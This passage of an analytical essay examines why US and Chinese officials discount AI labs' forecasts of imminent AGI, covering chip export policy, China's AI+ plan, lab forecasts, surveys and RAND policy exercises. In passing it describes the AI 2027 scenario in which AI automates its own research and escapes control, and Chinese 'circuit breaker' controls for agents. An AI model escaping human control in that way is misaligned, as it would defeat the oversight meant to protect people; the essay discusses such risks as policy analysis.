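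The H200 decision is harder to explain this way. Officials had defended H20 sales by arguing that the chip was inferior and would give China little advantage. They could not say this of the H200, which American companies were still using to train frontier models. But Trump withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so he evidently saw some value in a hardware lead. The Wilson Center also noted in August 2026 that he had not made major changes to Biden's underlying controls. These choices fit a belief that the competition will be long, and that America should stay a generation ahead while earning money from older chips. They are very hard to reconcile with a belief that a lead of a few months might soon be decisive.

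### What the labs forecast in 2025

The labs had given the administration a different view. In its March submission for the Action Plan, Anthropic wrote that it expected that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined these as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as a human worker does, and work alone on tasks for hours, days or even weeks. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, for tighter chip controls and for the government to keep its ability to test models. The advisers accepted much of the practical advice but left out the forecast that had motivated it.

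Sam Altman's essay "The Gentle Singularity", published in June, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called AI's help with research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and expected systems that could work out new insights to arrive in 2026. He wrote that the change would happen "bit by bit" and feel manageable to those living through it, but he expected progress to become much faster if AI let researchers do ten years' work in one. Two months later, Sacks announced that the rapid takeoff had not happened. This conflicts only partly with Altman's essay, which described a takeoff that starts gradually.

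In October Altman said that OpenAI's internal goals were to have "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added that OpenAI might fail completely. These goals directly concerned recursive self-improvement, and although they were not predictions, OpenAI must have thought they were possible. Three months earlier, Washington had removed automated AI development from its list of risks.

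Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was more cautious. In January he put human-level AI three to five years away. In March he said that many of the abilities needed for AGI would appear "over the next five to 10 years", and that one or two further breakthroughs might be necessary. The difference may come more from definitions than from a change of mind. Even his longer estimate put AGI between 2030 and 2035, well within the working life of a data centre's power station, so an official who trusted Google DeepMind over Anthropic would have had less reason to hurry but no reason to dismiss AGI.

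In the autumn the argument became a dispute between Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Sacks. Clark had said at the end of August that progress was still on track for Anthropic's forecast. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, published in October, Clark (2025) compared people to a child who turns on the light and finds that the creatures in the bedroom are real. He wrote that some were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was not about to go into a hard takeoff. Sacks replied that Anthropic was spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. Both had interests at stake, since Anthropic gained from being thought powerful and responsible, while Sacks had spent his career investing in technology companies.

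The administration could call imminent AGI a myth and still benefit from investors who took the labs' view more seriously and spent money in the hope of building it. Economic growth depended on this spending. CSIS calculates that American output grew by only 0.1 per cent in the first half of 2025, excluding data centres and other information-processing equipment and software.

### Dissent in the government and Congress

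Vance was less dismissive than his Paris speech suggested. In May he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI automates its own research and escapes control. Douthat asked whether the government could pause development if it had to. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans subject to its AI. He evidently took the scenario seriously, but the possibility of a fast takeoff gave him a reason to doubt that America could pause. His remarks did not lead to any visible policy.

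Much of the Action Plan was uncontroversial in Congress. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that many of the plan's proposals, including computing power for researchers and better evaluations, matched the recommendations of an earlier House report on AI. The Senate did oppose Trump on 1 July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI laws from his budget bill. Most senators who explained their votes talked about children, artists and the rights of states. In December Trump ordered his officials to challenge state AI laws anyway.

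Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal came closer to the labs' concerns. Their September 2025 bill, which Congress did not pass, would have required developers to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing, and the department to recommend how to oversee AI that approached superintelligence.

The chip sales drew broader opposition. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, objected to the H20 decision within days. In October the Senate approved a measure to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but negotiators left it out of the final defence bill. On 4 December senators from both parties proposed blocking sales to China of any chip better than the H20 for 30 months. A fixed term makes the most sense to people who think those particular years will matter. Four days after the proposal, Trump approved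 sales of the H200.

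## 2025–2026: Beijing promotes adoption while some Chinese labs speak of superintelligence

China's cabinet published its own AI strategy on 26 August 2025, five weeks after the White House released the Action Plan. In the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), ministers told every province and ministry to work AI into six fields:

| Field | Some of what officials are to promote |
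|---|---|
| Science and technology | Models for scientific research, shared data sets, quicker routes from discovery to product |
| Industry | AI in design, production and supply chains, farm drones and robots, AI in finance, law and transport |
| Consumption | AI phones and computers, connected cars, household robots, companionship apps |
| People's livelihoods | Virtual teachers, health assistants, help with elder care, new ways for people to work alongside AI |
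| Governance | City management, public tendering, disaster warning, policing |
| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for poorer countries, a leading role for the United Nations |

The AI+ Initiative does not call for building AGI. It comes closest in its passages on models and chips, which support several technical approaches at once, cheaper ways of training, and research on very large computing clusters. Ministers wanted to use AI in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers, and to steer investment towards fields that create employment. They expected China to have "fully entered" an intelligent economy by 2035. The Party had chosen 2035 as its date for modernising the country long before ChatGPT, so the date is not a forecast about AI, but ministers evidently saw no reason to bring it forward.

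At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead in AI had not done more damage to relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and had listened to the American labs, he would find that lead "nearly intolerable". Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, answers that Chinese officials care more about spreading AI through the economy than about AGI. He quotes ChinaTalk's observation that some delegates to the 2023 session of China's legislature cheered for an AGI "moonshot", while most delegates a year later thought AGI was distant and had little to do with China's economic problems. If Xi agrees with the later delegates, he could tolerate second place at the frontier. Alternatively, he might strongly dislike being second but lack the chips to change it.

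### How officials count adoption

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps with little supervision. *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) describes the target as putting AI applications across 90 per cent of wide parts of the economy, but the official target covers only new smart devices and agents. The State Council did not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households, companies or products sold.

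Suppose that in a town of 100 adults, 92 own a phone with a built-in AI assistant, 40 use it in a given month and 10 rely on an agent for their work. Adoption could be reported as 92, 40 or 10 per cent, but only the last figure would be of much use for understanding the economy.

In December 2025 Chongqing, a south-western municipality of more than 30 million people, issued an AI+ action plan with an adoption target of over 70 per cent by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and over 80 per cent by 2027. In July 2026 the city government issued a longer AI plan for 2026–2030 with 13 targets, including 90 per cent adoption by 2030. The plan gives no adoption level for 2025, so officials had promised to pass 70 per cent within the year without publishing a starting figure. They still had to set up a system of statistics for the "intelligent economy", following national arrangements.

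Chongqing classifies its adoption target as an expectation. Only two of the 13 targets are binding, and both concern content. Illegal information may make up at most 5 per cent of training data, and at least 90 per cent of model output must pass inspection.

Estimates of Chinese adoption differ widely. Microsoft puts it at 15.4 per cent of working-age people, while the China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, found 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population, and 602 million by December. Microsoft uses data from its own products, which probably capture Chinese apps poorly, whereas the Chinese centre surveys people and counts light users. In a 2024 survey for the software company SAS, 83 per cent of Chinese organisations reported using generative AI, compared with 65 per cent of American ones. But only 19 per cent of the Chinese organisations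 had fully implemented it, against 24 per cent of the American ones.

China has a stronger claim to lead in spreading its models abroad. Brookings notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China probably has the most users and the most popular free models, but nobody has shown that its companies get more out of AI than American companies do.

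### How ministries and provinces carry out the plan

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, coordinates the initiative, and each ministry writes a plan for its own field. One of the first, the NDRC and National Energy Administration's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), calls for research platforms and for training people in both energy and AI. In January 2026, eight central agencies posted a plan for factories, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The agencies want to select 1,000 model enterprises and apply "three to five general purpose large models" deeply in manufacturing. A plan for schools, which CSET translated as the *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026), followed in April.

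Provinces and cities turn these plans into projects. Chongqing intends to have 50 "future factories", 50 future schools, 30 future hospitals, 15 future care homes and five future farms. Such targets reward officials for opening sites, whether or not the AI in them is useful. The city also offers vouchers for computing power and free desks for one-person AI companies. It wants a fivefold increase in the computing power it can allocate between 2025 and 2030, or about 38 per cent a year. That would be fast growth for most industries but slow for a city that expected a takeoff before 2030.

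Chongqing funds a General AI Research Institute to work on systems that handle many fields, learn and evolve by themselves, and make decisions based on values. The institute is also supposed to help with emergency services, medicine, schools and traffic. Under a heading that calls for speeding up the "endogenous evolution" of AI agents, the city's plan includes measures such as libraries of reusable knowledge, a market for agents' skills, common interfaces and "sandboxes" where agents can make mistakes safely. These measures are much more ordinary than recursive self-improvement, which the phrase seems to describe. A foreign analyst who searched Chinese plans for mentions of self-evolving AI could easily make too much of the heading.

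### General AI in the Five-Year Plan

China published its 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, on 13 March 2026 (CGTN, 2026). The draft had more than 50 references to AI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*. The AI chapters of the plan's Chinese text mention general AI once, at the end of a sentence that encourages work on agents, robots, swarm intelligence and models that handle several kinds of data. The phrase is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore paths for developing general AI".

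The term's meaning was unclear when the Politburo used it in 2023, but here the context helps. In the next sentence, the drafters call for general-purpose large models and specialised industry models to develop side by side. They use a different term, 通用大模型, for the general-purpose models, so they probably meant something more ambitious by "general AI", close to AGI. The previous five-year plan did not mention it, so AGI has gained some standing as a national research goal. But "explore paths" suggests that the drafters did not think anyone yet knew how to achieve it, and they set no date or budget for it and assigned it to no laboratory. The word for superintelligence, 超级智能, does not appear in the chapters on industry, science and AI.

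The document uses more urgent language for technologies such as chips than for very large AI computing clusters. It orders "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing, but only feasibility studies for the clusters. It calls for building infrastructure somewhat, but not too far, ahead of demand and warns against wasteful investment. In AI, it tells officials to take the lead in industrial applications. Its list of future industries includes nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-controlled robots, but not general AI.

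The targets for 2030 also assume a fairly normal economy. Urban unemployment is to stay below 5.5 per cent, research spending is to grow by at least 7 per cent a year, and life expectancy is to reach 80. The plan calls for a coordinated response to AI's effects on employment, but its unemployment target assumes those effects will be limited. Governments everywhere leave takeoff out of their economic projections, so the targets alone are weak evidence of what Beijing expects. The contrast between extraordinary measures for chips and feasibility studies for clusters is better evidence, because the same people chose both.

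### Whether China can pay for it

Singer argues that the AI+ Initiative will fall well short of its targets because it copies a method that worked under better conditions. In the mid-2010s, Beijing promoted "Internet+", the use of internet services in traditional industries. The central government announced what it wanted, and local governments and private investors supplied money. Many projects failed, but some succeeded. At the time, investors were creating an average of 238 new venture funds a year. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017.

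By early 2025 venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half in a year. Funding in the second quarter was $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Singer blames slow growth, trade conflict and investors' fear of unpredictable regulation. He also thinks AI needs investors who will wait longer for returns than they did with the internet. Mobile payments already worked when companies began to spread them, but a hospital may need months or years to fit AI into its medical routines, computer systems and regulatory requirements. Local governments are too indebted to make up the whole shortfall.

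Private investment has since partly recovered. Zhipu and MiniMax, two start-ups that build large models, together raised more than $1 billion when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Venture capital was never the only source of funding. In February 2025 Alibaba announced plans to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That is roughly $4.4 billion a quarter, nearly as much as the venture total that worried Singer.

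But Alibaba's spending on data centres does not help a provincial hospital adapt its records, so Singer's point that integration is slow and costly still holds. Better models should weaken it, since agents can now do much of the programming that such a hospital would once have had to buy. China could easily reach 90 per cent by counting devices generously and still miss the economic transformation that the targets are supposed to measure.

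### Eddie Wu's road to superintelligence

Brookings finds that Chinese AI companies talk less than American ones about AGI as a turning point in history, and names Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions. Liang gave his main interviews before 2025. Wu made his fullest statement on 24 September 2025 at Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou, a month after the State Council released its plan.

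Wu told the audience that AGI was now certain to arrive and was only a starting point. The final goal was superintelligence that could improve itself and surpass people in every respect. He described three stages:

1. AI learns from the written knowledge of humanity and becomes able to reason.
2. AI acts in the world by using tools and writing programs, while people set its goals. Wu thought the industry had reached this stage.
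3. AI learns directly from raw data about the physical world and improves itself, including by redesigning its own training systems and model architecture.

The third stage is recursive self-improvement, but Wu, who ran one of China's largest companies, gave no date for it. He said that, to prepare for superintelligence, Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, which is growth of about 26 per cent a year. More efficient chips would make computing power grow faster than that, but a successful cloud business might still grow at such a pace without any takeoff. He also expected the world to end up with five or six giant cloud platforms, which implies that none would have a decisive advantage.

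Wu therefore shares the American labs' view of where AI is going, but he did not claim that it would get there suddenly or that whoever got there first would dominate. He also had a commercial interest in promoting this view, because Alibaba rents out computing power and benefits when customers believe they will need ever more of it. Alibaba's shares rose by about 9 per cent in Hong Kong that day.

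### Other Chinese labs

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could start to cause serious job losses within five to ten years, and could take over most of the work that people still do within 10 to 20 years. This forecast is much slower than Anthropic's. Chen was positive about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society, and thought AI companies should warn the public. A few weeks later, in the technical report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the gap between the best closed models and open ones such as its own seemed to be widening.

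Some Chinese companies have started to talk about AI helping to build AI. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot said in a 2025 interview that making agents work well on unfamiliar tasks might require using AI to train AI. In March 2026 MiniMax said its M2.7 model had taken part in its own development by running experiments and revising the software around it. American labs had made similar claims months earlier. The Chinese statements show that researchers there are trying the first steps of a feedback loop, but not how strong the loop is.

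ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is pursuing both AGI and wider adoption of AI. In January 2025 it set up Seed Edge, a research programme for long-term work on AGI without pressure for quick results. It also sells cloud services and runs Doubao, a popular chatbot. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself, but Brookings reports that such phones have already had trouble accessing WeChat.

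At a meeting in Beijing in January 2026, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, warned that the gap with American labs might be growing, despite the success of China's open models. He had a good reason to say the opposite, because his company's shares had started trading two days earlier. At the same meeting, Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. If they are right, a Chinese lab that believed in a fast takeoff would have to expect an American lab to get there first, which may be one reason so few Chinese labs talk about fast takeoff.

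### What limits the Chinese gap

Lin said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research on its next models, while Chinese labs used most of theirs to serve customers. A United Nations scientific panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (quoted in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

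Chinese labs have responded by making each chip do more. One method is quantization, which stores the numbers in a model less precisely. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2,000 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number and 500 gigabytes at four bits. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so the model fits on four of these chips instead of 15. Brookings notes that Moonshot has built four-bit precision into training. Quantization makes AI much cheaper to run, which helps adoption, but a lab that wants to run thousands of experiments still needs chips.

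After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Beijing made the chip shortage worse by limiting imports to protect the market for domestic chips. Like Trump's decision to sell, this is hard to reconcile with a belief that a fast takeoff is near. Chinese officials may have feared hidden tracking devices in the chips, or a sudden new ban once companies depended on them. Even so, they were accepting slower progress over the next few years in exchange for an independent chip industry later, which makes sense only if those years are unlikely to be decisive.

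Government funds, computing vouchers and pilot sites also mostly reward companies that deploy AI in factories, clinics and offices. A start-up that takes this support has to assign engineers and chips to those customers. Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for long-term research from their other businesses, and DeepSeek long relied on its founder's hedge fund, which helps explain why these three have had the most freedom to pursue AGI.

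Executives also know that publicly disagreeing with the government can hurt their companies. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days they halted his payments company's stock market listing, and in 2021 the government fined Alibaba 18 billion yuan in a competition case. Wu's speech carried much less risk, because he presented superintelligence as a reason to build cloud services that every industry could use. A Chinese chief executive would contradict policy only by arguing that superintelligence was two years away and that factory applications were a distraction. No prominent one has publicly done so, either from caution or because none of them believes it.

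Beijing and the Chinese labs that speak of superintelligence therefore disagree widely about where AI will end up, but little about the next five years. Wu and the State Council both want more data centres, better Chinese chips, open models and agents in every business. They would start to disagree seriously if AI began to improve itself quickly, because someone would have to decide whether factories or researchers got the chips.

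### Risk and governance in 2026

Chinese officials have paid more attention to the dangers of advanced AI since 2025. That September, a standards body working with the internet regulator issued a second version of its AI safety framework, which lists loss of human control as a risk and preventing it as a principle. The five-year plan calls for managing AI's risks throughout its life cycle, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The State Council had earlier treated safety mainly as a matter of opaque models, false answers and biased algorithms.

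Some of this has reached local government. Chongqing's government wants to limit the behaviour of highly autonomous agents and build a "circuit breaker" and a "one-key control" for AI security. These tools would be as useful against a cyberattack or large amounts of banned content as against an agent that went out of control. The city lists them with its computer network defences and has set no binding target for either tool.

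Abroad, Beijing has mostly promoted access to AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi took up the idea at that year's summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the organization. Tanner and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Xi used the occasion to present China as the leader of a new global AI order. The planning agency released a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, one of which is security.

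The new organisation, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, is supposed to help countries cooperate on innovation. This puts the AI+ Initiative's sixth field into practice and does not depend on any belief about takeoff. It also suits governments' priorities. When the United Nations consulted governments, companies, scientists and civil society before its own AI meeting in Geneva that month, most groups ranked safety first, but governments chose help with building their own AI capacity.

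## Why governments discount the labs' short timelines

Officials in Washington and Beijing have heard for years that very powerful AI may be close, but most of the plans they had made by early 2026 assumed otherwise. They have seven main reasons to discount the labs' forecasts:

- The labs profit from being believed.
- Some of their earlier forecasts missed or shifted.
- "AGI" has no agreed test.
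- The strongest evidence is inside the firms.
- Officials rely on economic statistics, which move late.
- Budgets and elections run to other timetables.
- Acting on the belief would require costly steps.

### The labs profit from being believed

A lab that persuades people it is close to AGI can raise more money, hire better researchers and ask the government for power stations or protection from rivals. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", warned national security readers about this incentive while Aschenbrenner was raising money for his fund. Kannegieter feared a repeat of the Cold War, when exaggerated threats led the United States to support coups and fight in Vietnam. His technical argument, that language models could not reason, has not held up, but his point about motive does not depend on it.

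A forecast can be right even if the forecaster has a motive to exaggerate, and some people with less to gain are also worried. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts and found little difference between those in industry and the economists, academic computer scientists and policy specialists, so working in the industry does not seem to shorten people's timelines much. But nearly all of the experts expected slower progress than the heads of the labs did. An official could conclude that the lab heads were exaggerating for their own benefit, or that they had seen evidence the others had not.

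### How much a warning should change an official's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far a warning should move someone:

odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if takeoff is coming ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose an official gives a fast takeoff a 5 per cent chance, and then a lab warns that one is coming. The official thinks the lab would be 90 per cent likely to give this warning if it were true and 60 per cent likely if it were false, since warnings attract investors either way. Out of 1,000 cases, a takeoff would be coming in 50, and the lab would warn in 45 of them. It would also warn in 570 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 615 warnings would be correct, so the official's estimate rises to about 7 per cent.

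The result is very different if the warning seems to cost the lab something:

| How the official sees the warning | Chance of it if takeoff is coming | Chance of it if not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free advertising | 0.9 | 0.6 | about 7% |
| Costly to the lab | 0.5 | 0.05 | about 34% |
| Apparently costly, but with a hidden benefit | 0.5 | 0.3 | about 8% |

Even if takeoff were coming, a lab would be less likely to give a warning that would hurt its own interests, so the first probability falls to 0.5. But it would hardly ever give such a warning without good reason, so the warning is much stronger evidence. If the official then suspects that the lab gains in some less obvious way, for example because new rules would hurt its smaller competitors, the warning loses nearly all of that added strength.

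The lab cannot fix this by sounding more certain. If the official in the first case became sure that the lab would always warn of a real takeoff, 0.9 would rise to 1, but the official's belief in a takeoff would reach only 8 per cent. If the official instead decided that the lab seldom gave false alarms, so that 0.6 fell to 0.1, that belief would reach 32 per cent. The motive officials attribute to a lab therefore matters more than its confidence, because the motive determines how often they expect false alarms.

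Warnings from several labs are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings, because the labs hire from each other, read the same research and have similar commercial interests. Three independent warnings of the first kind would raise a government's belief in short timelines from 5 to about 15 per cent, so three warnings from the labs should raise it by less.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. The request seems to go against their employers' interest in moving fast, which would put it in the second row of the table. A suspicious official could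 move it to the third row, because the employees asked for tools rather than an immediate slowdown, and because pacing might protect the companies already in front. David Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in 2025.

Such suspicion is sometimes justified. But an official who always finds a hidden benefit when a lab issues a warning against its own interests can't learn anything from the labs, even when they are right.

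### Forecasts that missed or moved

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known public predictions about AI. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five and marked four of those as missed. The four misses were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and an older one by the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton that radiologists would become obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a small sample, and the website picks the best-known predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

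Forecasters also change their dates. In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid 2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who had both helped write the scenario, had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent. An official might reasonably wait for the dates to settle, though a forecaster who never changed them in response to evidence would deserve less trust.

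The best reply is that the progress the labs forecast has arrived months late rather than decades late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that lab leaders were almost the only group that was too optimistic. Progress they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which nobody has been able to test, a lab's "two years" would mean two to six years. Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he benefits if short timelines look sensible. But he also reports his own mistakes, including giving AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

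### What surveys and independent forecasters expected

Officials who distrust the labs can consult people with less at stake, who until recently gave much later dates. When Murphy and colleagues ran their first surveys in the summer of 2025, lab leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert on the panel gave a 23 per cent chance that 2030 would look most like "rapid" progress, the scenario closest to some of the lab leaders' claims, and a 28 per cent chance that progress would almost stop.

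In April and May 2026 the panel's organisers asked about AGI itself. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and expected this agreement in 2050 if it came. The panel's superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, expected AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave it a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and 50 per cent by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

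Newer results have overtaken several of the forecasts that anyone can check:

| Forecasters and date | Forecast | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics | AI did so in September 2026 |
| Expert panel, summer 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | AI did so in September 2026 |
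| Expert panel, 2025 | Median score of 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | By the end of 2026, AI completes software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

FrontierMath consists of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions chosen in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent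 mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

The outside forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by 2026, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Their failures on mathematics do not prove that AGI will come much before 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those with longer timelines. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree by decades about AGI because they differ on whether the tests measure most of what matters.

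But solving the Navier–Stokes problem is real research rather than a test, and the researchers' median forecast was 28 years too late. The panel also made its 2050 forecast before any of the autumn's mathematical results. By 19 November, Defense One, a publication read by military officials, was reporting that experts it interviewed thought superintelligent AI might arrive within a year or so (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). An official could still doubt a fast takeoff at the end of 2026, but the older surveys were no longer a good reason to.

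### No agreed test for AGI

The expert panel's definition of AGI shows why a government would find the term hard to use. The system must be commercially available, outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. This definition works well for economic forecasts, but it excludes a system that a lab used only for its own research, even if that system had already started a takeoff. It also excludes a brilliant codebreaking system that cost ten times as much as a human codebreaker, though an intelligence agency would willingly pay for it. Metaculus defines AGI by four other conditions, so part of the 17-year gap between its median and the panel's may come from the difference in definitions.

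Participants at an expert meeting in January 2026, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), thought that definitions of AGI based on benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods or affect military outcomes. These questions are the best reply to officials who dismiss AGI as too vague, because a government can leave the term undefined and still decide what it would do if AI began to perform half of a lab's research.

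### The strongest evidence is inside the firms

Outsiders can barely see what would be the most important evidence of an approaching takeoff, which is how much AI speeds up a lab's own work. Kannegieter wrote in 2024 that if labs had secret breakthroughs, they should publish them for others to check, and that until then the gaps in the argument would remain. This is a fair standard for a scientist, but a company that published such results would help its competitors.

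*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, shows how much depends on this information. The forecasters estimate how many times faster AI makes a lab's programmers, and subtract one to get the extra speed. In Daniel Kokotajlo's simple version, the extra speed doubles every five months. The Automated Coder arrives when programmers are 20 times as fast, so the wait in months is:

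5 × log₂(19 ÷ present extra speed)

Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up in April 2026, which gives an extra speed of 3 and a wait of about 13 months. Kokotajlo's estimate is twofold, which gives 21 months. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which gives 33 to 44 months. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The same formula gives a wait of anywhere from about one year to nearly four, depending on a speed-up that only the labs can measure well. Even when METR later got access to Anthropic's internal data, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

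Officials can demand access to the labs' unpublished evidence because, unlike a journal, they can promise to keep it secret. If a government has not asked to see that evidence, it has a weak excuse for discounting the labs' short timelines on the grounds that evidence is missing.

### RAND's Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has run role-playing exercises on how senior officials would handle such claims. RAND says participants in each two-hour session play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, and the group recommends a response. Girven, writing for the team, counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders taking part for more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players a session.

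Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, summarise six runs of the scenario called Two Moonshots, which has two turns:

1. American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months.
2. A leading American company asks for direct government support, because its system has passed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

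The players had to decide how much to believe each claim. The company made its claim openly and had an obvious reason to exaggerate, because it wanted help. The technical claim about China was implicit in the 12-month schedule. A leaked decision to spend $200 billion is good evidence that Chinese leaders believe in AGI, because they did not make it to impress Washington, but it is much weaker evidence that the schedule is realistic.

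Players argued about what was holding the companies back and often recommended investment, looser energy regulation or access to sensitive government data. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Because they had no way to check, they based their recommendations on their prior views. Those who thought that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead favoured aggressive action, while those who worried most about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. How much time they thought they had depended on how they defined AGI.

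The exercise shows that even people who take AGI seriously can fail to agree on a response when nobody they trust can verify the claim. It does not measure how often real officials disbelieve labs. The scenario made both claims urgent, and nobody faced real consequences for a wrong decision.

### Slow statistics and political calendars

A takeoff would show up late in economic statistics. According to Todd, AI assisted with about 5.7 per cent of American work by the end of 2025. If it saved a quarter of the time on that work, output per hour would rise by about 1.4 per cent. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT came out, that is less than half a per cent a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

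Most people who expected rapid AI progress also expected the economy to look normal at this stage, so normal economic figures are weak evidence against the labs' short timelines. Officials may still read them as evidence that the labs are wrong. AI companies' revenue is an earlier sign of progress than economy-wide figures. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than superforecasters had expected by the end of the year, though a full year at that rate would equal only about a third of one per cent of American output.

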